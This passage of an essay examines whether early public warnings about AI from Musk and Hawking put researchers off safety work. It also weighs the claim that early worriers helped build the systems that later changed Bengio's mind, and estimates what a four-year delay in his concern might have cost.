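Hinton and Bengio are the best-documented cases, but they are only two people, and newspapers are more interested in a pioneer who regrets his life's work than in one who has not changed his mind. Many less famous researchers might have been put off by talk of demons in 2015 without a reporter ever asking them about it. The surveys do not rule this out, because they show only that researchers as a group became more favorable to safety research in the years that followed.

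The progress that changed people's minds was partly connected to the warnings. Musk co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews, henryaj argues that people who worried about AI early on helped build the systems they feared. Amodei and Paul Christiano helped develop a way of training language models on people's judgments of their answers, which made the models useful assistants, and Amodei pressed OpenAI to build much larger models. As henryaj admits, others might have done all this anyway. If they would not have, the early alarm indirectly helped produce the systems that convinced Bengio. That would be an important effect of the warnings, but it would not have depended on how researchers felt about the people who gave them.

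Even if advances in AI capability would have changed researchers' minds eventually, a few years' delay could matter a great deal, especially if the danger is near. Had Bengio been as worried when he read Russell's book in 2019 as he was in 2023, he would have had four more years to work on safety. By his later estimate, human-level AI would probably arrive between 2028 and 2043. Four years is 44 percent of the time between 2019 and 2028, and 17 percent of the time between 2019 and 2043.

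But blaming Musk or Hawking for those four years would require some evidence that they made Bengio less receptive to Russell. Bengio's own explanation is that the machines in his laboratory performed poorly and that he felt good about his work.
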